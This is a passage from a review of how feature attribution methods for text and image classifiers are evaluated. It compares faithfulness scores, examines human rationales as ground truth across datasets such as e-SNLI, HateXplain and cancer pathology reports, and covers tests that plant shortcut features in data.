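### What the methods scored

The table shows results for the strongest classifier, BERT. Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent a word, producing hundreds of values. The L2 version combines these into one value by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and the mean version averages them.

| Method | MAP: e-SNLI | MAP: film reviews | MAP: tweets | Area: e-SNLI | Area: film reviews | Area: tweets |
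|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

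MAP values from different datasets are not comparable. People marked about half the words in a tweet but only 7% of those in a film review, so random scores reach a MAP of 0.573 on tweets and only 0.079 on reviews. A rough correction is to calculate how much of the gap between random and perfect a method closes. The L2 version of input × gradient closes 47% of the gap on e-SNLI, 47% on tweets and 12% on film reviews.

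The L2 version leads in every column except faithfulness on film reviews, where no method does clearly better than random scores. The plain gradient comes closest at 49.1, but its standard deviation over five trained classifiers is 9.2. The gradient methods only match random scores on this measure, and LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion do worse.

The reviews' length may explain part of this. The first masking step removes about 83 words from an average review, more than the 56 that people marked, so the test can't show whether a method ranked the most important 10 or 20 words correctly. Atanasova and colleagues also don't mention a workaround for BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the classifier presumably never received the last third of an average review.

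The way gradient values are combined matters as much as the choice of method. Averaging them drops input × gradient from first place in faithfulness on e-SNLI to roughly the level of random scores. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between words. One of their reported results looks like an error, because Shapley sampling and random scores have exactly the same area and standard deviation on e-SNLI.

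The study measured three other properties: whether the scores predict the classifier's confidence, whether classifiers with similar internal activity receive similar explanations, and whether similar texts receive similar explanations. Averaged over all five properties, an L2 gradient method came first in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and LIME came first in two. LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion were best at predicting confidence but needed much more computation. On film reviews with BERT, Shapley sampling took about 4,500 times as many operations as input × gradient, and LIME took about 750 times as many.

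For BERT on e-SNLI and tweets, the same method leads on both faithfulness and agreement with people, so these results do not show ERASER's gap between the two measures. A gap does appear when classifiers are compared. On e-SNLI, input × gradient was more faithful for a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, than for BERT (an area of 31.6 against 37.1), but its explanations for the CNN agreed less with people.

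### A classifier with almost nothing to explain

Atanasova and colleagues trained each classifier five times from different random seeds. The average F1 scores on the test sets, with their standard deviations, were:

| Classifier | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweet Sentiment Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.892 (±0.002) | 0.856 (±0.018) | 0.781 (±0.009) |
| CNN | 0.768 (±0.002) | 0.773 (±0.005) | 0.730 (±0.007) |
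| LSTM | 0.793 (±0.009) | 0.567 (±0.019) | 0.727 (±0.004) |

The LSTM does better than the CNN on e-SNLI and about as well on tweets, but on film reviews it scores barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Atanasova and colleagues also applied every method to untrained classifiers with random weights, and the results show how little the LSTM learned from the reviews. Training it raised the MAP of input × gradient (L2) only from 0.107 to 0.110, while training BERT raised it from 0.079 to 0.193.

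Yet the LSTM has the best faithfulness scores of any classifier on film reviews, with areas between 35.9 and 46.0, because the measure uses F1 itself and not its fall from the starting value. A classifier that starts with an F1 of 0.567 has a small area under its curve regardless of masking order. Anyone who compared areas across classifiers without checking their accuracy would conclude that the worst classifier had the most faithful explanations.

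Atanasova and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to the length of the reviews, but their data can't separate this from the shortage of training texts. Movie Reviews has only 1,399 training texts, 393 times fewer than e-SNLI, and they are 30 times as long. The tweets slightly support the length explanation, since the LSTM did about as well as the CNN there with a twenty-fifth of e-SNLI's training volume, but 22,000 texts is still far more than 1,399. None of the three datasets is small with short texts or large with long ones. Training the LSTM on 1,399 randomly chosen e-SNLI pairs would have isolated the effect of volume, and cutting each review to its first 27 words would have roughly tested the effect of length.

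The division of the film reviews probably made little difference to this result, because adding all 199 test reviews to the training set would have enlarged it by only 14%. The design of the classifier mattered more. BERT had already learned much about English from other texts, and it reached 0.856 when trained on the same 1,399 reviews. The combination of BERT and an LSTM in ERASER reached 0.970 with 1,600. Researchers who have few annotated texts can therefore start from a pretrained model instead of moving texts from the test set to the training set.

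### Why LIME led in one study and not in the other

LIME had the best faithfulness scores on both e-SNLI and film reviews in ERASER, but here the L2 gradient methods beat it on both. The two studies differed in nearly every part of the test:

| | DeYoung and colleagues | Atanasova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | BERT followed by an LSTM | BERT alone, a CNN and an LSTM |
| Quantity measured | Confidence in the predicted class | F1 over the test set |
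| Share of words removed | 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% | 0 to 100% in steps of 10 |
| Method of removal | Deletion | Replacement with a mask token |
| Gradient methods | Simple gradient | Three methods, each with two ways of combining values |
| Film reviews in the test | Tenth fold | Ninth fold |

Because all of these changed together, the two papers don't show which change reversed the order. The change in what was measured is a plausible cause. LIME fits its weights to changes in the classifier's output when words are removed, and ERASER scores almost the same thing, whereas F1 changes only when the classifier loses enough confidence to change its predicted label. LIME was among the best at predicting confidence, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

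Chance may also have contributed. Across the five BERT classifiers trained on e-SNLI, LIME's area had a standard deviation of 10.8, compared with 2.3 for input × gradient (L2). DeYoung and colleagues don't report how much their results varied across retrained classifiers, so it is unclear how much LIME's lead in ERASER depended on the particular classifiers they trained.

### Cancer reports with specialists' rationales

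Metzner and colleagues instead wanted to know whether human rationales make a classifier more accurate and its explanations more plausible, so they needed most of the rationales for training. They used 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. The classifier had to identify which of 69 organs or tissues the cancer began in.

The rationales were a by-product of quality control. Software assigned diagnoses to incoming reports, and specialists checked about 10% of the diagnoses made with sufficient confidence. A specialist who disagreed with the software's first choice entered the correct diagnosis and highlighted the words that supported it. A typical rationale has 14 words, about 4% of the report.

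| Part | Reports | Reports with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 87,252 | 87,252 |
| Validation | 19,385 | 0 |
| Test | 22,012 | 2,446 |

The test set contains 2,446 reports, only 2.7% of those annotated but still twelve times the number of film reviews that Atanasova and colleagues tested on. Its weakness is that all the reports come from cases in which software had been confidently wrong, so a method's scores on them may not carry over to ordinary reports. Processing had also lost the positions of the highlights, so Metzner and colleagues counted every occurrence of a highlighted phrase as marked. For the 452 test rationales of only one or two words, this could include mentions that the specialist never considered relevant.

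### Extra rationales against extra reports

Metzner and colleagues gave the classifier each rationale as a separate short training text, labelled with the same diagnosis as the full report. This added 96,679 texts, since some reports had more than one rationale. Any improvement could have come from the larger number of training texts, so they also trained a control model on the original reports plus 96,679 more labelled reports without rationales. These extra reports had the same mix of diagnoses as the rationales and came from different tumour cases.

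The comparison used Clinical-Longformer, a transformer pretrained on medical text that can read 4,096 tokens at once, and a version of it with an extra attention mechanism for words and phrases. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each diagnosis, so rare cancers count as much as common ones.

| Training texts | Standard model: accuracy | Standard model: macro-F1 | Extended model: accuracy | Extended model: macro-F1 |
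|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and extra reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Extra reports helped more than rationales in every column, but by very different margins. Rationales produced 9% of the macro-F1 gain from extra reports for the standard model and 71% for the extended model. The remaining difference of 0.008 for the extended model is less certain than it looks, because Metzner and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals for macro-F1 as though it were a simple proportion of 22,012 reports. Several cancers have fewer than ten reports in the test set, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

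The control also differed from the rationales in ways other than the highlights. A full report is about 40 times as long as a rationale, so the control model saw far more text. Its extra reports were selected at random, whereas all the original training reports came from the software's mistakes. New Jersey supplied 83% of those original reports but only 49% of the test reports. If the extra reports were closer to the test set in these respects, that similarity accounts for part of their advantage.

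The results were erratic when there were few rationales. Metzner and colleagues added 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancers, and overall performance usually fell slightly. For thyroid cancer, the standard model's F1 rose from 0 to 0.226 with 100 rationales, then dropped to 0.089 with 1,000. Keeping only rationales that were sufficient for a model to make the diagnosis did not consistently improve performance either.

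### Whether the rationales were worth their cost

Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants higher accuracy should pay for more labelled reports, not for rationales on reports that already have labels. However, they matched the two options by number of texts, not by cost. The timings by Zaidan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the cost. If marking a rationale along with the label takes twice as long as giving the label alone, each rationale costs about as much as one more label. In that case the comparison is fair, and the extra reports are the better purchase. Adding a rationale to a report labelled earlier costs more, because the annotator has to read the report again. Metzner and colleagues therefore agree with the earlier advice to collect labels and rationales together.

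*ER-Test* (2022) tested this question more directly. Its researchers timed annotators on a sample of 200 texts, then built training sets that would each take the same total time to annotate, some with additional labels and some with rationales. A similar comparison would show how much an hour of a cancer specialist's annotation improves accuracy.

Rationales can be a better investment in other settings. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) prices an image label at 1.2 cents and marking the important region at 3.6 cents. Training with marked regions reduced the number of images needed by a factor of at least three, and sometimes ten when the training set was very small. An image with both costs 4.8 cents, four times the price of a label alone, so the method saves money only when the reduction is greater than fourfold. Annotation would cost 60% less with a tenfold reduction but a third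 more with a threefold one.

The way a model uses rationales also affects their value. In preliminary runs, Metzner and colleagues used the highlights to direct the standard model's attention, which gave a macro-F1 of 0.573. Adding the rationales as separate texts gave 0.562 with the standard model and 0.592 with the extended model. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that only some human rationales contain enough information for a model to make the prediction. Training procedures adapted to this variation raised accuracy on MultiRC by 3%.

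Metzner and colleagues found that training on rationales slightly improved plausibility. On the 2,446 annotated test reports, they checked how much of each rationale fell among the words with the highest attention scores. Overlap was greatest for the model trained on reports and rationales. Adding extra reports instead of rationales produced a similar overlap for word-level attention but a lower one for phrase-level attention. For any model trained on rationales, such overlap is not evidence of faithfulness.

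In another experiment, they trained the standard model on reports with the highlighted rationales removed. It reached an accuracy of 0.881, compared with 0.885 with the full reports and 0.801 with the rationales alone. The rest of a report therefore usually contains enough evidence for the diagnosis. An attribution method that points to words outside the rationale may be describing the model correctly, so low overlap with the rationale is weak evidence against the method.

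### Keeping annotated texts for the test

The cancer data would allow a better division for comparing attribution methods. The registries held about 1.57 million reports with a known diagnosis, of which about 172,000 had rationales. Researchers could train on reports without rationales and keep every annotated report for testing. They would lose very little accuracy, since adding 96,679 rationales to the training data raised it by at most 0.004. The classifier would also never have seen the kind of highlights used to test its explanations.

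The film-review dataset doesn't allow this, because it has only 2,000 reviews and nearly all of them have rationales. Researchers could train on labelled reviews from another source, such as IMDb, and test on all the annotated ones. They would first have to remove reviews that appear in both collections and check that the classifier still performs well on the older, annotated reviews.

Researchers who use a large language model without further training can keep all the annotated texts for testing, but the model may already have been trained on those texts. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) warns that such models' high accuracy on SST, a public sentiment dataset, may be due to SST being in their training data, which may also have included the human rationales. The cancer reports are less likely to be in a model's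 training data because they contain protected health information and are not public, but this also means other researchers cannot freely download them to check the results.

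## How far human rationales can serve as ground truth: an audit of annotated datasets

Keeping annotated texts for testing is useful only if the annotations are a sound standard to test against. The cancer reports gave one reason for doubt, because a classifier trained on reports without the passages specialists had highlighted did almost as well as one trained on full reports. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, looked for similar problems in six datasets. They applied removal tests to the annotators' marks, as they would to an attribution method's output. If a classifier's predictions barely change when the marked words are removed, those words are a poor standard for judging what it relied on.

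### Six datasets and four classifiers

| Dataset | Texts | Average words | Share marked | Exhaustive, according to Carton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 115,859 (1,049 with rationales) | 52 | 19.1% | Yes |
| SST | 9,620 | 19 | 34.6% | Yes |
| Movie Reviews | 2,000 | 774 | 11.3% | No |
| MultiRC | 32,091 | 322 | 22.9% | Yes |
| FEVER | 76,051 | 321 | 24.0% | No |
| e-SNLI | 568,939 | 21 | 25.2% | Yes |

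WikiAttack consists of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. SST consists of snippets from film reviews. Its annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase but did not mark reasons, so Carton and colleagues built rationales by keeping each phrase whose rating was stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it.

They trained logistic regression, random forest and LSTM classifiers, as well as RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. RoBERTa was the most accurate, so most of their results concern it. They also made small changes to ERASER's two removal scores. They defined sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in confidence, so that higher is better, and in both scores they counted a rise in confidence as no change.

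Human rationales did not score especially well. Deleting all the text people had marked lowered RoBERTa's confidence by an average of only 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. Sufficiency was 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC. In five of the six datasets, the rationales looked less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the simpler classifiers, probably because a weak classifier's confidence is low to begin with and can't fall much, so almost any selection looks sufficient.

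### Measuring against an empty text

Carton and colleagues therefore compare each fall in confidence with the fall that occurs when the classifier receives an empty text, which they call the null difference:

null difference = max(0, confidence on the full text − confidence on an empty text)

normalized sufficiency = 1 − (fall with the marked words alone / null difference)

normalized comprehensiveness = fall without the marked words / null difference

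They limit both scores to between 0 and 1. (Their printed formula for normalized sufficiency is longer but reduces to this one.)

Suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that a comment is an attack. Its confidence in that label is 0.80 on the marked words alone, 0.35 without them and 0.05 on an empty text, so the null difference is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.15/0.90 = 0.83, and normalized comprehensiveness is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. In a second, polite comment, the annotator marked nothing. The classifier is 0.97 confident that this comment is harmless, and 0.95 confident on an empty text. The empty rationale's plain sufficiency is high, at 0.98, but its normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.02/0.02 = 0.

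In the WikiAttack data, one friendly comment had a plain sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default. Across the dataset, plain sufficiency was higher for harmless comments than for attacks, although annotators had marked almost nothing in the harmless ones. After normalization, the marked text in harmless comments was barely more informative than an empty text.

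On FEVER, deleting the evidence initially seemed to matter more for claims that a text refutes than for claims it supports, but the difference disappeared once normalization removed the effect of the classifier's default bias. On Movie Reviews and MultiRC, similar gaps remained after normalization, so the classifier's bias does not explain them. The marked words matter more for negative reviews than for positive ones, and more for false answers than for true ones.

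The correction can fail when the null difference is small. Logistic regression on SST often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, and its normalized scores were very high. With a null difference of 0.05, a fall of 0.04 in probability gives a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.80. The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled, so one measurement on one trained model is a weak basis for comparing datasets.

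Researchers still use these scores. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies them to methods that explain predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. It also reports how F1 changes when the classifier reads only the extracted passages or only the rest of the text.

### Accuracy on the marked words alone

Confidence can fall without changing any predictions, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. They tested RoBERTa on full texts and then on the marked words alone. They also trained and tested a new RoBERTa on only the marked words.

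In four of the six datasets, accuracy was higher with only the marked words than with the full text in at least one of the two tests. On MultiRC, sufficiency was only 0.85, yet the classifier trained on full texts became more accurate when it read only the marked sentences. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell. Judged by accuracy, the rationales were good for FEVER, MultiRC and Movie Reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and WikiAttack.

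On e-SNLI, accuracy dropped when the original classifier was given only the marked words, but recovered strongly after retraining on them. Carton and colleagues suspect that uneven marking between classes contributed to this result. The annotation rules did not let annotators mark the first sentence of a neutral pair, so a classifier trained on marked words can recognise a neutral pair by its missing first sentence rather than by the evidence.

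### Fidelity curves

Two rationales can have the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness even if one is concise and the other includes many unnecessary words. To tell them apart, Carton and colleagues randomly dropped 5% of the marked words, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and recalculated both normalized scores at each step. They call the resulting graphs fidelity curves. The dropped words rejoin the unmarked text, so comprehensiveness changes as well as sufficiency.

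| Kind of rationale | Sufficiency as words drop out | Comprehensiveness as words drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Padded with irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Words that depend on each other | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

When an annotator marks "superb" and "delightful" in a review and either word is enough for a positive verdict, omitting "superb" from the rationale does little harm to sufficiency. Comprehensiveness drops sharply, though, because "superb" stays in the text outside the rationale and is enough to restore the prediction. In an e-SNLI pair where one sentence has a man sitting and the other has him lying down, the contradiction depends on both verbs. Omitting one from the rationale greatly reduces sufficiency but not comprehensiveness, because that verb alone can't restore the prediction.

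Movie Reviews, WikiAttack and SST showed the redundant pattern, while e-SNLI and MultiRC showed dependence. For FEVER, both curves fell quickly. Carton and colleagues call this a sign of irrelevance, but under their own scheme it indicates concise rationales. They suggest that the split reflects the type of task, since the first three datasets ask for a judgement on one text and the others compare a text with a claim, question or second sentence. With only six datasets, they could not separate the effect of task type from that of the annotators' instructions.

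### The second "great"

Human rationales are less reliable as ground truth when annotators mark only some of the redundant evidence in a text. In their review of 65 datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a text in which "great" appears twice and the annotator marks it once. The mark is a valid justification, but the model may have used the other occurrence.

Take the invented review "A great cast and a great script." The annotator marks only the first "great". A classifier is 0.92 confident that the review is positive, 0.90 without the first "great" and 0.50 without either. Two methods explain the prediction:

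| Words selected | Token F1 against the annotator | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| First "great" only | 1.00 | 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42 |

The second method found everything the classifier used but lost a third of its agreement score. No method can come first on both measures here. Carton and colleagues found a real example in WikiAttack, where an annotator had marked one insult and missed another. The marked insult had a sufficiency of 1.0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.001.

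Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that researchers should not use non-exhaustive rationales to score methods that are supposed to find all the evidence. They also warn against requiring every valid explanation to be exhaustive. For example, one "great" is reason enough to call a review positive. Exhaustive marking is needed to make the two kinds of test compatible.

It is hard to tell from a published description whether a dataset's rationales are exhaustive. DeYoung and colleagues considered FEVER's rationales more or less exhaustive, but Carton and colleagues did not. Both teams considered e-SNLI exhaustive, but Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that its creators accepted an explanation of a contradiction if the annotator had marked at least one piece of evidence. Carton and colleagues are also inconsistent about MultiRC, which they list as exhaustive and later describe as not expected to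 be. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore ask dataset creators to publish the exact instructions or the annotation screen. ERASER's newly annotated texts avoid this uncertainty, but there are only 524 of them.

### Labels that no highlight can justify

More thorough marking does not help when a label depends on something being absent. A comment is harmless because it contains no insult, so annotators have no word to highlight. In WikiAttack, annotators marked about 35% of the words in attacks and less than 5% in other comments.

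Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have the same problem. In one, the first sentence describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the second describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The pair is neutral because the first sentence does not mention running. An annotator can highlight the words about running, but that does not show that the first sentence leaves this information out. Wiegreffe and Marasović explain that e-SNLI's highlights were collected only as a step towards written explanations, and that only the written explanation justifies a neutral label. They recommend asking, before any annotation or evaluation, whether highlighting can explain the label.

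*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted words only in the hateful and offensive ones. For normal posts, Mathew and colleagues gave every word the same weight. These equal weights can be used for training, but not to check whether a method's explanation of a normal post is correct.

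### Dropping classes

The simplest remedy is to remove the classes that cause problems. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, trained classifiers to rely more on the words that people mark. They dropped neutral tweets from Tweet Sentiment Extraction because the rationale there is usually the whole tweet. They also dropped HateXplain's offensive posts, which do have rationales, because they overlap too much with the hateful ones. They kept normal posts but scored only the explanations of hateful posts.

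The last column below shows the agreement between LIME and human rationales before any training on rationales, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. These values are calculated from the absolute and relative improvements that Resck and colleagues report. The HateXplain rows are for logistic regression and the tweet rows are for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Version | Texts | Average tokens | Average marked tokens | LIME's agreement |
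|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, all classes | 19,228 | 23.4 | 3.3 | 0.58 |
| HateXplain, no offensive posts | 13,749 | 23.9 | 3.4 | 0.65 |
| Tweets, all classes | 27,378 | 17.0 | 9.2 | 0.81 |
| Tweets, no neutral tweets | 16,330 | 17.5 | 4.7 | 0.67 |

Dropping a class removed 28% of the posts and 40% of the tweets, and it moved the scores on the two datasets in opposite directions. Judging by the averages, people marked about 97% of the words in a neutral tweet. Almost any ranking of the words agrees with a rationale that broad, so neutral tweets raise every method's score without testing it. This also explains why random scores did so well on tweets in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, who kept all three classes. The smaller tweet dataset is the better test, although it can't be used to measure how well a method explains a neutral prediction.

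### Borrowing labels from other tasks

Researchers can also build rationales from annotations made for another purpose, as Carton and colleagues did with SST. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) does this with two well-known collections in which linguists labelled names and types of phrase. One task built from the name labels, for example, is to decide whether a sentence mentions a person, with the words of the name as the rationale. The paper also uses a third collection, which marks the argumentative parts of sentences, for the task of deciding whether a sentence contains an argument.

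This yields 14,041 training and 3,453 test sentences for names, 8,936 and 2,012 for phrases, and about 4,000 and 1,200 to 2,000 for arguments, all without new annotation. It also largely solves the problem of the second "great", because the original annotators were supposed to mark every name. Sentences without a name still have nothing to highlight.

The borrowed rationales cover 41% of the words in the argument data, but only 7% in the name data and 1% in the phrase data. Kamp and colleagues trained models to predict which words belong to the rationale and compared them with a rule that gives every word the more common label. On phrases, the rule had an F1 of at least 0.97, and no model improved on it by more than about 2%. On arguments, the rule scored between 0.39 and 0.47, and models improved on it by 43% to 86%. Although the phrase dataset is large, F1 leaves little room to distinguish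 a good model from a trivial one on it.

Kamp and colleagues mainly asked whether sufficient rationales also help a classifier learn, and they found no reliable link. For BERT, the correlation across six tasks had the expected sign (−0.49), but with so few tasks it could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For individual texts, the relation was reversed. When BERT had learned from rationales to recognise arguments on new topics, it was right on 95% of the texts where removing the unmarked words reduced its confidence most, and on 33% of those where confidence fell least or rose. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding words, not the quality of the rationale. However, part of the pattern arises because they measure confidence in the correct label. With two labels, that confidence can fall by more than 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, which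 means the prediction was right.

### Annotators who disagree

All these remedies assume a single correct set of marks. HateXplain has two or three sets for each hateful or offensive post, and they often differ. Agreement on the label was only 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For 919 posts, the three annotators chose three different labels, and Mathew and colleagues left these posts out of their analysis. They averaged the highlights for the rest, so a word that two of three people marked counts more than one that only one person marked.

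Kamp and colleagues compared the union of the marks (every word that anyone highlighted) with the intersection (only the words that everyone highlighted). Both versions keep all 15,379 training and 1,924 test posts. The union was more sufficient for all four models they tried, which is unsurprising because a longer selection keeps more of the text and the full text is always perfectly sufficient.

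They also report that training with the union mostly worked better than training with the intersection. With ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, the union raised F1 by 22% and the intersection by 14%. But the baseline models, which never used the rationales and should have performed alike, scored 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the intersection comparison. The final F1 is therefore about 0.61 with the union and 0.62 with the intersection. Most of the union's apparent advantage comes from variation between training runs.

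*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more ways of combining marks, on HateXplain and on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments annotated by two experts. The results below are for a BERT classifier whose attention was trained to match the combined marks and then used as the explanation.

| Marks used in training | HateXplain: token F1 | HateXplain: area under curve | HateBRXplain: token F1 | HateBRXplain: area under curve |
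|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Randomly sampled words | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Graded by share of annotators | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions, which preserve disagreement, generally score better. In these rows, graded marks lead only on HateXplain, where agreement on the highlights was 0.49, while the majority vote leads on HateBRXplain, where agreement was 0.62. Graded marks may suit datasets with more disagreement, but these two also differ in language, number of annotators and number of classes, and the experiments used a single random seed. The third row gives reason for caution about token F1, because training on randomly sampled words scored almost as well on HateXplain as training on the majority vote.

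Some recent studies have a language model propose rationales and ask people to check them. For *Learning to Explain* (2026), two people verified 195 examples from a version of SST (agreement 0.84) and 51 from CoLA, a dataset on whether sentences are grammatical (agreement 0.64). Both people saw the same suggestions, which may have made their answers more alike. The paper also lists 0.46 for HateXplain, but this figure is not comparable because it measures agreement on labels. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses the same kind of annotations but only 50 examples from each of three datasets, to balance the datasets and limit the cost of querying language models.

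### What agreement with people is worth

Sarpong and Commey note that showing what a model used takes a controlled test, such as one with planted features, however carefully people mark the evidence. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research indicating that people may also lack direct access to what shaped their own judgements. In some experiments, people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes had been secretly altered. A highlight may therefore also fail to show why the annotator chose the label. In HateXplain, the person who highlighted a post had sometimes not labelled it.

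Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem because it rewards explanations for being convincing. Resck and colleagues defend it on the grounds that they change what the classifier relies on without changing the explanation method. They also cite an argument that when two explanations are equally correct, the one closer to human reasons may serve users better.

That argument applies only when the two are equally correct, and often they are not. Mathew and colleagues trained a recurrent network to direct its attention to the highlighted words. Attention matched the highlights better than LIME did (0.841 against 0.685), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.343 against 0.281). The benefit to users also has to be shown separately, because overlap with an annotator's marks does not measure whether anyone understood the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness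 Matter?* (2026) describes the results of user studies as mixed.

Agreement can still be evidence of faithfulness if the marked words pass the tests that Carton and colleagues applied. In the invented attack comment above, the marked words had a normalized sufficiency of 0.83 and a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.67. The classifier clearly depends on them, so a method that ranks them near the bottom has missed something important. In the example of the man who sits in one sentence and lies down in the next, the two marked verbs had a sufficiency of 0.002, so a method that also highlights other words may well be right. Researchers should require good scores on both measures because, as Shanklin and colleagues proved, the two can favour different selections.

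Checking a text this way takes only four runs of the classifier: on the full text, the marked words, the remainder and an empty text. However, the test set would be smaller and less varied, because it would include only texts on which the classifier relies on the same words as people do. It would leave out texts on which the classifier has learned a shortcut, such as reading the numerical rating in a film review.

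## Datasets altered so that the right explanation is known

People hope attribution methods will expose faults such as a classifier judging film reviews by their numerical ratings. Human rationales can't test whether a method does this, because annotators mark the praise and not the "8/10". Researchers can instead plant a shortcut in the data and train a model that has to use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues did this with bird photographs and beer reviews in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021).

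### Relabel, plant, train, check, score

If every photograph of one species carried a watermark, a network could still ignore the watermark and recognise the bird. Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the link between picture and label before adding the watermark. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so recognising the bird does not help to predict them.

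Next they alter the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive. They train a network on the result and measure its accuracy on altered test images. If the accuracy is reliably above the limit, the network must be using the planted feature. A model can exceed the limit by chance on a small test set, and the binomial distribution gives the probability. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, a model that ignored the watermark would reach 95% accuracy less than once in 10⁴³ attempts. With r = 0.8, it would reach 85% about once in 20, which is too often for that score to prove that a model used the watermark.

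Only then do they run the attribution method, and compute

attribution percentage = absolute scores inside the planted region / absolute scores over the whole image.

With random labels and a nearly perfect network, this should be close to 100%. The region has to include every place where any class was altered. For example, if positive images carry a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so a method that highlights that edge is right.

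Earlier datasets with planted features kept their original labels. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it was accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal, so the background could not be assumed to be the correct explanation.

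### Saliency maps on bird photographs

For the image tests, Zhou and colleagues chose species that a network easily confuses and collected 1,200 photographs of each from Flickr, using 1,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They planted one of five features: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels or a watermark. The five methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), GradCAM (which builds a coarse heat map from the network's late layers), LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

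Of 100 networks trained on random labels, the test used the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently scored close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the planted region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would get 40% there, so SHAP closed about half the gap between random and perfect. The measure is also lenient, because a method that highlighted only a single planted pixel would score 100%.

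The methods often found a watermark when it was present, but did worse on images where its absence was the reason for the prediction. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so more dependent on the planted feature, only SHAP's scores on watermarks clearly rose too. SHAP also did better on large watermarks than on small ones, although faint artefacts are the ones people need help finding.

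A network trained on random labels is unusual because it learns nothing about birds, so Zhou and colleagues also varied r from 0.5 to 1. When r is above 0.5, the planted feature's correct share of the credit is known only as a range. If r = 0.8 and the network is perfect, adding the planted feature first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1.0, and adding it after the bird raises accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1.0. The average gain is at least 0.35 out of a total of 0.5, so by the logic of the Shapley value the planted feature should receive at least 70% of the credit. In general, the minimum share is 1.5 − r. As r rose, SHAP's scores fell as they should for watermarks but not for the other planted features, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

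### "A" and "the" in beer reviews

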